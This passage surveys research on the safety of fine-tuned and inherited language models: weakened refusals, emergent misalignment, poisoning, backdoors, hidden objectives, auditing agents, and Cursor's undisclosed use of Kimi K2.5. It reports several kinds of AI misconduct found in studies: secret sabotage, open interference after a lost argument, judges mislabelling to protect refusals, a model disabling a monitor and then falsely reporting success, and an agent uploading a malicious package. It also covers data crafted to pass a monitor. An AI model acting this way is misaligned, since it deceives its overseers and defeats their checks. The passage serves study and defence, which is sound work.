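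In one simulation, an AI agent at a research laboratory has objected to an experiment and lost the argument. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In the most fully described run, it replaced the data the experiment depended on with zeros and then reported success. None of the Claude models interfered secretly, but Opus 4.6 interfered openly, without permission, in 13 of 20 runs, and the newer Opus 4.8 did so in 5.

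Another of their findings matters to anyone who uses one model to test another. They gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help maintain a system for monitoring citizens. The judges only had to label whether the model had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no.

In one version of the prompt, developers would use correctly labeled transcripts to train this kind of refusal out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86 percent of 90 attempts, and the figure for Opus 4.8 was 74 percent. When the prompt reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, the figures were 17 and 3 percent. Judge models from other companies made far fewer errors, though Lynch and colleagues had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally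 important.

A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 7 percent, but the model then gave no usable label in 76 percent of attempts, mostly because it declined to choose. Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label 27 percent of the time when given the original definition and an explicit option to abstain.

Reversion to pretraining does not seem to explain these errors well. The judges' errors protected the kind of ethical refusal that Anthropic's later training encourages, so the later training may have contributed to them. Lynch and colleagues did not test this. A company that uses a model to grade its safety tests would be wise to have people check a sample of the labels, especially where the correct label leads to something the model might object to.

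Anthropic's assessments of its newest models are mixed. The July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes it as the company's most aligned model so far on an automated audit. The September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports a slight regression in misaligned behaviour and raises the estimated alignment risk from "very low" to "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the risk was still low for the models Anthropic released in November.

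A model's awareness of being tested makes such assessments harder to interpret. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic's audit linked this awareness to a choice the model made in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. The system card gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse. In 2025, Opus 4 had behaved very differently depending on whether it believed or doubted the scenario. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also acknowledges that misalignment limited to certain contexts may be "harder to find and more harmful than we expect".

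Some failures have already occurred outside simulations. When Anthropic investigated a series of cybersecurity incidents involving Claude, it found that the models had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been willing to cause harm to complete a task. In the incident that most worried Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Anthropic considers these incidents more serious than the instances of the same behaviour in its earlier system cards.

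## Side effects of narrow fine-tuning on refusals and general conduct

Perplexity and Anthropic were trying to remove unwanted behaviour. Most companies that fine-tune a model just want it to do a particular job better, and they expect its developer's safeguards to stay unchanged. But those safeguards can weaken even when the training data have nothing to do with safety. Training a model to have one narrow flaw can also make it behave badly in general.

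### Refusals that weaken by accident

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) first stated the problem clearly. Fine-tuning on a few examples written to undo a model's safety training was enough to do so. Fine-tuning on common, harmless data sets also weakened the safety training, though less. The paper warned that even impeccable safety training might not survive a customer's fine-tuning.

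Cao, Lyu and colleagues tested this on a larger scale in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026). They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless data sets. They gave each version 288 harmful requests and had other language models judge the answers. In 84 versions, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points.

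In one test, Llama-3.1-8B refused to give instructions for robbing a bank. After training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, it began its reply by advising the user to research the bank's security. After the same amount of training on school mathematics problems instead, it still refused.

The other models mostly followed the same pattern. General instructions usually weakened refusals, while mathematics problems and medical exam questions usually did not. But the mathematics problems raised OLMo-2-13B's compliance by 23 to 35 points. The researchers repeated each run with three random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made during training, and compliance differed by as much as 26 points between seeds.

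### Where the failure lies

A model that stops refusing may have lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or its internal states may still separate the two while its answers no longer reflect the difference. Cao and colleagues used linear probes to find out which had happened. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in a model's internal state by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The researchers fitted probes to the original models, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

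They took readings at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that the software adds after the request to mark the start of the assistant's turn. The model computes the first word of its answer at that second point.

The separation at each point is the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores. Suppose harmful requests average 10 in the original model, harmless ones average 0, and the spread is 2, so the separation is 5. If fine-tuning halves the gap to 5 and widens the spread to 2.6, the separation falls to about 1.9, which is 38 percent of the original.

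| Median share of the original separation that remained | Refusals weakened | Refusals kept |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, end of the request | 103% | 101% |
| Harmfulness, end of the template | 38% | 87% |
| Length of the request, end of the request | 99% | 99% |
| Length of the request, end of the template | 58% | 72% |

Fine-tuning did not make the harmfulness probes less accurate at the end of the request, even in a model that complied with 92 percent of harmful requests. At the end of the template, the probes' readings for harmful requests shifted towards harmless. Fine-tuning disturbs this position in general, since it also changed the readings for length, which is unrelated to harm. But the harmfulness readings followed the loss of refusals much more closely than the length readings did.

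The internal change also came early. The researchers checked 40 of the LoRA runs during training, one for each combination of model and data set, and 22 of these ended with weakened refusals. In those 22, the median separation at the end of the template had fallen to 50 percent after 200 examples, about nine-tenths of the way to its final 45 percent. Compliance had by then risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points.

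The failure thus seems to occur between recognising a harmful request and starting the answer. It is as if the fuel display still measured the fuel correctly but no longer lit its lamp. This location fits Loos and Eberle's finding that much of what a model learns through LoRA depends on a few tokens that are the same in every training example. But the probes show only what information is present, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the change at the template causes the loss of refusals. Their runs lasted only 200 steps, and the experiments on forgetting French suggest that longer training might weaken the model's recognition of harmful requests too.

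If the fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests, a company that has the weights could monitor requests to it with a probe from the original model, but would have to recalibrate the probe first. At their original threshold, the probes at the end of the request caught only 27 to 51 percent of harmful requests from other collections, even in the original models. Their near-perfect scores had come partly from differences between the collections that supplied the harmful and harmless requests.

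### Scores that depend on the test

Fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, compared four tuning methods on four models, in a project whose industrial partners included the aircraft maker Bombardier. LoRA and a similar method generally preserved safety better than two methods that leave the network unchanged and train only extra inputs placed before the user's text. Leaving every original weight untouched therefore does not guarantee that the safeguards will hold. The effect also depended on the base model, with Gemma's safety declining most, Llama's staying fairly stable and Qwen's improving slightly.

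Results for public models are similarly mixed. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested eight derivatives of a small Llama model, which scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than the version with assistant training. One scored 6 points higher. The eight include Meta's own pretrained model, which never had the safeguards, and without it the average drop is about 3 points. Derivatives of a small Qwen model showed no average drop. Han and Takahashi deliberately included some unsafe models, so these figures do not describe a typical downloaded model.

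Part of the disagreement comes from the measurements. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, one copy complied with 73 percent of 440 unsafe requests and another with 82 percent. Some of that gap may come from randomness in the answers, since repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores. All their fine-tuned models did worse than the originals, so the uncertainty was about how much safety they had lost.

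Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that fine-tuning can appear to make a model safer or less safe depending on the test questions and how the answers are judged. After training on mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another. When a smaller Llama model was trained on general instructions, the share of answers that one judge rated harmful fell, while the share that another judge rated compliant rose. The judges were measuring different things, because an answer can engage with a dangerous question without giving dangerous help.

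Some of the worst scores had little to do with safety. Training a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on multiple-choice science questions raised its measured rate of harmful answers from 27 to 49 percent. But models trained this way often answered safety questions with a single letter, and the judge labelled many of these answers unsafe, even though answering "C" to a question about how to make a poison gives the user no useful information.

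The results from Cao and colleagues are less vulnerable to this problem. Their judges could label an answer incoherent, and two judges from different companies agreed on whether the model had complied in 98 percent of answers. A safety score for a derived model is of little use to a certifier unless the base model was given the same test and scored by the same judge, and someone has checked that the answers make sense.

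### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change conduct other than refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw that the assistant did not mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also began to answer harmless questions unrelated to code with harmful advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's.

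In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The researchers therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intent the answers imply. Inserting flaws into someone's program without telling them suggests an intent to harm them.

A follow-up in Nature, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), reports a misalignment rate of about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and almost none for weaker models. By then, other groups had produced rates of up to 40 percent by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips on extreme sports. The effect also appeared in a model that had only been pretrained, so it does not depend on a developer's assistant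 training.

Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. A company that tested only refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. It rose when the researchers asked for replies in a format that resembled the training data, such as a Python string. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a LessWrong forum post, objected that the headline rates relied on hand-picked questions or on this kind of formatting, and pointed out that insecure code had produced rates of only 4 to 6 percent in Qwen2.5 models.

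Newer measurements give this objection some support. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports misalignment rates between 2 and 5 percent in six measurements of models trained on insecure code. One model trained on an "educational" version, like the harmless control in the original experiment, had a rate of 6 percent. The margins of error overlap too widely to show that the control was worse, but the contrast was much less clear than in GPT-4o. Other narrow training in the same paper produced rates of about 27 percent, so the evidence for the wider phenomenon does not come from insecure code alone.

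The main explanation is that narrow training strengthens a general tendency the model already has. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises two lines of evidence for this. One group found internal features associated with a "misaligned persona" whose activity predicts and can control the bad behaviour, which fits the persona selection model. Another found that different kinds of bad training data push models towards much the same internal representation of misalignment.

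That second group also argues that the broad change is more stable than a narrow one and fits the training data better. To give bad advice only about medicine, a model has to learn both to give bad advice and to stop when the subject changes. A data set containing only medical questions has no examples of stopping, so nothing in the training penalises bad advice about law or money.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes a stricter definition of the effect and introduces a benchmark based on it. A bad answer counts only if both the question and the content of the answer lie outside the subject of the training data, and if the fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour rather than just reducing its ability. Insecure code inserted into a cookery answer would not count, and neither would nonsense from a model that has lost the ability to write coherently.

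### Harmless-looking data with side effects

A careful reader can spot insecure code or bad medical advice in training data. In October 2026, Anthropic tested whether training data could cause misalignment without looking suspicious. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned while passing an automated monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured Claude, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences.

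Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched in bulk for small data sets that read like ordinary training material but would each produce one of eight chosen behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or encouraging drunk driving. In one method, a language model wrote descriptions of possible data sets, and a program kept the most successful ones and altered them slightly for the next round.

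The program scored each candidate data set by fine-tuning a model with 1.7 billion weights on about 150 examples and testing the result. The search produced 6,575 data sets that worked. One consisted of everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated, distressed apologies. Seventy-two percent of the data sets also had their intended effect on all five other models the researchers tried.

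The researchers then asked machine learning specialists to read some of the data sets and pick the side effect from the list of eight. Many data sets caused several of the behaviours, so a random guess would have been right half the time. The 21 specialists whose answers counted were right 63 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86 percent of the time, but it often answered "resisting shutdown". About two-thirds of the data sets caused that behaviour, so someone who gave that answer every time would have scored slightly higher than the specialists.

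The researchers in both studies searched for deceptive data, so their results do not show how often a company would encounter such data by chance. Many of the side effects that Ye and colleagues found were modest, and some did not recur when they trained on the same data again. But they also cite Anthropic's finding that a data set meant to teach business skills had accidentally made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which led the company to change its training for Opus 4.8.

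### Reading the data or testing the model

When engineers change conventional software, they can use a change impact analysis to identify which parts they don't need to retest. A company might seem able to do the same for a fine-tuned model by checking the fine-tuning data, the only part of the model it can read in full. If the data contained only mathematics problems, the company could argue that the base model's safety tests still applied.

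Reading the fine-tuning data is not enough to predict whether a model's refusals will weaken. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same mathematics problems, refusals stayed intact in seven of the models but weakened in OLMo-2-13B. In four of their 40 combinations of model and data set, refusals weakened by ten points or more with some random seeds but not with others.

Reading the data can still catch obvious flaws before training, and an AI reader may suggest side effects that the company would not have thought to test for. But the company also has to test the derived model on harmful requests and on ordinary questions from outside its subject, including some in the format of the training data. It has to repeat those tests whenever it retrains the model, even if the data has not changed.

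## Searching an inherited model for undocumented behaviour

Fine-tuners can test for problems they anticipate, and refusal discovery can find censored topics that nobody listed. But an inherited model may also have other behaviours that nobody has thought to test for, and engineers cannot rebuild its records from source code as they did for the Ada library. Other inspection methods are hard to evaluate on an ordinary model because nobody knows what there is to find. Researchers therefore plant a behaviour in a model and test whether people or programs that don't know what it is can find it.

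### Behaviour behind a trigger

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only after a trigger, such as an odd phrase. It is similar to mode 7 in the fuel display, except that no engineer can find it by reading the code. Someone who can only type prompts has to guess the trigger. If the trigger could be any three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take about 4,000 years.

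In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built "sleeper agents", models that behaved well until a trigger appeared, to test whether safety training would remove such a backdoor. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. In some cases adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers. A company that inherits such a model and adds its own safety training could therefore see its test scores improve while the backdoor remains.

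Hubinger's team planted its backdoors after pretraining. An outsider might also be able to plant one by publishing text that a developer later collects for pretraining. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, mixing in documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models, the poisoned documents supplied about one training token in 620,000. Even a developer with a full list of its sources could easily overlook them.

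Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complicated behaviours may take more documents to implant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive assistant training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

A company might check a suspect batch of fine-tuning data by training a model on it alone. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that this check can fail. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy trained on those lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time, and still answered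 everyone else in English.

In the first batch, the name always appears with the number task, so the data do not show which of the two goes with German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that training mostly attaches German to the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without any link to German, which makes the name the better predictor of German.

The same thing happened with a more worrying behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating a grading program, each paired with a prompt that asked the model to cheat. Under that prompt, the model's rate of misaligned answers peaked at 6.7 percent, compared with 4.3 percent before training. When four-fifths of the examples were clean, the rate under that prompt peaked at 15.7 percent, but it stayed below 5 percent under an ordinary prompt.

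These experiments used small models and data that the researchers constructed. Dilution also does not always strengthen a trait. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study in which replacing a quarter of the data with an unbiased model's output nearly stopped a trait from spreading. But a reviewer who approves each batch separately could still approve a harmful combination.

### Why ancestry matters

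The number lists contained no German words but still passed on the trait through subliminal learning, the effect that gave one model its preference for pandas. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. They called the model that writes the data the "teacher" and the model trained on it the "student".

Cloud's team found that the effect did not occur between models that had started from different random weights. Their theoretical explanation applies to models that share a starting point, such as a teacher that is a copy of the student with slightly altered weights. Training the student to imitate this teacher's outputs on any subject tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's had moved, and so to give the student the teacher's trait. In a network with different starting weights, the same movement need not produce the same trait.

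A company that fine-tunes on another model's answers needs to know which model wrote them and what that model was derived from. If that model and the company's own descend from the same Qwen release, a trait may pass between them even after every visible mention of it is removed from the answers. The usual records of a data set, such as its subject, size and licence, would not reveal this risk.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) repeated the experiment with models that had no assistant training and found that a transfer could occur even when teacher and student did not share starting weights, pretraining data, size or architecture. A shared starting point is still a reason to look harder, but a data set can be unsafe without one.

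A student model may also acquire a different trait from the one its teacher had. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teacher models a favourite colour and found that their students often became more likely to name a related colour. A company that tested a student only for its teacher's known trait could miss the trait the student had acquired.

The training method also matters. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation. Clarke and colleagues also produced it with full fine-tuning, but in most of those runs the German answers disappeared as training continued.

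### Auditing games

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a hidden objective in a version of Claude. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes the exercise. The researchers invented about 52 biases for reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One bias was favouring recipes that include chocolate. They trained Claude to exploit these biases and to hide this.

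Four teams then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and samples of its training data found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model through an online service, and it failed despite extensive efforts. One successful technique was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had been trained to conceal the objective only when writing as the assistant, so the messages it wrote as the user sometimes revealed the objective.

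A company that fine-tunes a closed model is in much the same position as the fourth team. But four teams and one model are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the exercise could not measure false alarms because the model did have a hidden objective.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to play it repeatedly. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents run in parallel raised this to 42 percent. The developers had used the same game while improving the agents, so these figures may overstate the agents' ability.

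Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test in *AuditBench*. They gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 percent with the most useful additional tool, a second model that wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text.

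The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. It averaged 51 percent on the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It averaged 22 percent on the hardest, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then had stronger training against admitting to it. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Someone who inherits a model without records doesn't know which kind it resembles.

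The scoring behind these rates also favoured the agent, which could submit ten guesses and needed only one to be correct. Since every model had a planted behaviour, wrong guesses carried no penalty.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of five versions of Claude, two of them benign. The researchers had trained the other three to sabotage Anthropic's work. When someone asked one saboteur to fix a crashing safety monitor, it switched off the monitor's checks and reported the problem solved. A human auditor working with an AI agent classified all five models correctly within two hours. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each benign model.

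Without the human, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two but lost it when summarising about 2,100 transcripts. The saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, so this was a basic test. A benign model given, say, a one-in-three chance of being a saboteur would also be hard to certify.

### How much the records help

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) measured both detection and false alarms in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. Their agent audited eight maliciously fine-tuned models and five harmlessly fine-tuned ones, 20 times each. In each audit, it gave the model a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that about 1 percent of the audits of harmless models would exceed it.

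| What the agent could use | Malicious fine-tuning detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The fine-tuning data | 23.1% |
| The data, questions to both models, and harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| All of these, with summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

The training data mattered mainly because the agent could learn from them what to try. In one attack, the model gave harmful answers only to requests written in a secret code. The agent worked out the code from three training examples, asked for bomb-making instructions in it, and decoded the reply. Without the data, it would have had little reason to try that code. In this experiment at least, inspecting the model worked much better alongside the records than in place of them.

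The 56.2 percent figure depends on allowing one false alarm, which is a 1 percent rate across the 100 audits of harmless models. If the threshold allowed none, the same agent would detect only 6.2 percent of the attacks. Some of the apparent false alarms were also partly right, because harmless fine-tuning had made those models less safe.

Egler and colleagues assume that the model was harmless before fine-tuning. This assumption is reasonable for a developer checking what its customers have done, but a company that inherits a model from someone else cannot take it for granted.

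### Comparing a model with its relatives

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base shows what the fine-tuning changed, but it may not reveal a backdoor that both models contain. To find inherited behaviour, a company needs to compare the model with an unrelated one, but those two models will also differ in many harmless ways.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, developed a way to sort through these differences. A crosscoder is a small network that describes two models' internal activations with one dictionary of features. These features are recurring patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea. Ordinary crosscoders tend to favour features that both models share. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model, then examined the features that appeared there.

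A program compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B without being told to look for political differences. One feature found only in Qwen corresponded to agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and strengthening or weakening it changed how much the model censored its answers. A feature found only in Llama made the model assert American superiority.

The method needs the internal activations of both models, which the researchers collected for 100 million pairs of matching tokens. It has no known detection rate on real models, because nobody has a complete list of how two of them differ. In artificial data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, the new design generally found more of those 102 than an ordinary crosscoder, but it also produced more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false alarms because, in a safety audit, missing a feature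 is worse than having an extra one to check. The method could still miss a flaw that both models share, or a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in the text used for the comparison.

### Matching a model on ordinary prompts

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) first fine-tune a public model that they assume is clean to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. This reference model learns how the suspect handles everyday requests, which removes differences unrelated to any hidden behaviour. Its training includes no examples of the hidden behaviour, so the two models should still differ where that behaviour is involved.

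For a new prompt, the auditor measures the distance between the two models' activations at each layer and adds up the distances. The researchers did this for 518 groups of ten prompts, each on one subject, and expressed each group's result as

*z* = (group average − average for ordinary prompts) / spread for ordinary prompts.

A *z* above 1.645 counted as unusual. In a normal distribution, 5 percent of values lie above that point, so an auditor should expect about 26 of the 518 groups to exceed it even in a model with no undocumented behaviour.

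One test model recited lines by the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 without setting off the backdoor, while prompts expressing obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7. An auditor who did not know the trigger could therefore still get close to it.

All eight models with backdoors scored at least 7 on prompts containing their actual triggers. This shows that the score responds to the triggers, but a real auditor would not have those prompts. How high related subjects ranked is a better guide to how useful the search would be in an audit, and this varied a good deal from model to model.

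The researchers also looked for censorship that they had not planted. They compared the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B with its assistant-trained version. Politically sensitive questions about China scored 5.0 and ranked first among the groups. When they compared two Llama 2 models in the same way, those questions scored below the average for ordinary prompts. Assistant training in general therefore does not explain Qwen's result, which points to something in Qwen's later training. Haselhorst and colleagues do not claim that anyone installed it deliberately. The signal was much weaker in a DeepSeek model, where no relevant group reached the top ten.

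An auditor needs the suspect model's activations, a clean reference model, and enough computing power for a short training run. The method is unlikely to find a trigger that is a meaningless password, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. It may miss behaviour that begins only well into an answer. It will also miss behaviour that is common on everyday prompts, because the reference model learns to copy it. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion weights.

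Someone who knows about the method might try to evade it. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter backdoor to keep the model's activations close to the public model's, the backdoor became unreliable. They conclude that the signal is hard to suppress without damaging the behaviour. But an attacker might be content with one version, in which the backdoor still worked 48 percent of the time and the Harry Potter prompts fell from first place to 31st.

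Another possibility is to have a model describe its own changes. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 real fine-tuned models from Hugging Face. They trained an add-on that makes a model report whether it has become safer, riskier or neither in a given category. For models and categories absent from the add-on's training, the reports were right 56 percent of the time for Qwen models and 52 percent for Gemma models. Always giving the most common answer from the training set would have been right 48 and 51 percent of the time. At this accuracy, the reports could help a company decide what to test first, but they are not reliable enough to justify skipping tests.

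### What a clean search is worth

A search that finds a backdoor gives a company good reason to reject the model. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose one in ten fine-tuned models on offer hides an attack, and a company audits one with an agent that detects 56.2 percent of attacks and raises false alarms 1 percent of the time. After a clean result, the chance that the model hides an attack is

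(0.1 × 0.438) / (0.1 × 0.438 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.047.

The audit has roughly halved the risk, from 10 percent to 4.7 percent. Five independent audits, all clean, would reduce it to about 0.2 percent. But repeated audits by the same agent tend to miss the same things. Using conversation alone, the agent tested by Sheshadri and colleagues found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. In one group of models, it found a planted hostility to AI regulation in only 1 of 16. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to separately written flight programs, because nobody could show that the programs failed independently.

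The detection rates also come from behaviours that researchers chose and planted. A tendency that arose by accident in pretraining may be spread more widely through the network and harder to recognise as a single behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their narrowly trained models may be easier to audit for this reason. Nobody can calculate a detection rate for natural behaviours without knowing how many there are.

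Marks told VentureBeat that if skilled auditors looked for a hidden goal and found none, this would provide "some assurance". That is fair, but a certifier needs to know that nothing unacceptable remains. An engineer tracing a program's code to its requirements can reach the last line and list whatever is still unexplained, but a search of a model has no such end point. The auditor of the saboteurs had two hours, and the agent in the 56-model test had to stop after writing 25,000 tokens. Both limits came from the search budget, so reaching them did not show how much of the model's behaviour remained unexamined.

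## Cursor's Composer 2 and the records owed for a derived model

An auditor who wants to compare a model with related models has to know which ones they are, and the seller may not say. In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of AI tools for programmers, released a coding model called Composer 2. According to VentureBeat, Cursor attributed the model's quality to its first "continued pretraining run", which means it had trained an existing model further. The launch post did not name the existing model, which was Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

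### How the base became known

A developer called Fynn found an internal identifier referring to Kimi K2.5 in responses from Cursor's programming interface and posted the discovery on X. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, Lee Robinson, a vice president, said the base accounted for roughly a quarter of the final model's training compute (the amount of arithmetic that training takes) and Cursor's own training for the rest. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, acknowledged the omission and said the company would be clearer about the origins of future models.

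In a statement of 20 March, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor therefore had permission to use Kimi, but its customers did not know that Composer 2 was built on it. A customer who read about a fault in Kimi would have had no reason to check Composer 2 for it.

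Cursor has since disclosed much more. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, names Kimi K2.5 as the base and thanks the team behind it. The full report, *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) by the Cursor Research Team, says Cursor chose Kimi for its speed and its results on three internal tests of predicting Cursor's own code, knowledge of programming, and keeping track of changing information. Cursor then trained the model on a large dataset made up mostly of code, and afterward used reinforcement learning to update all its weights.

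That training had side effects. The model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to ignore every tool except the command line. Cursor watched for such behavior and sometimes added rewards to correct it. Moonshot could not have documented these problems, because they arose after it released Kimi.

Cursor's later disclosures are less complete. Composer 2.5 also uses Kimi K2.5, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the model's additional training data as undisclosed. According to Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台* (2026), Cursor announced in June that it was training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, without Kimi. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August. Faisal's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that in November Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, told two congressional committees that it would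 explore phasing out Chinese open models because of geopolitical risk.

The report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China found that American companies already use such models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. The committees worry about China in particular, but the use of a base model from any country is just as hard to track.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

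The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. The Act does not say when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

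The new provider's duties are normally limited to the modification. The provider must document what it changed, adopt a copyright policy for the new training data, and publish a summary of that data. The duties are broader if the base model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The modified model is then also classed as having systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

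If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the base has systemic risk, and otherwise a third of 10²³, the level above which the Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose. This fallback is usually stricter. For example, if a developer used 9 × 10²⁴ operations and kept the figure secret, the normal threshold would be 3 × 10²⁴, but a modifier who could not estimate the figure would face a threshold of about 3.3 × 10²², one-ninetieth as much.

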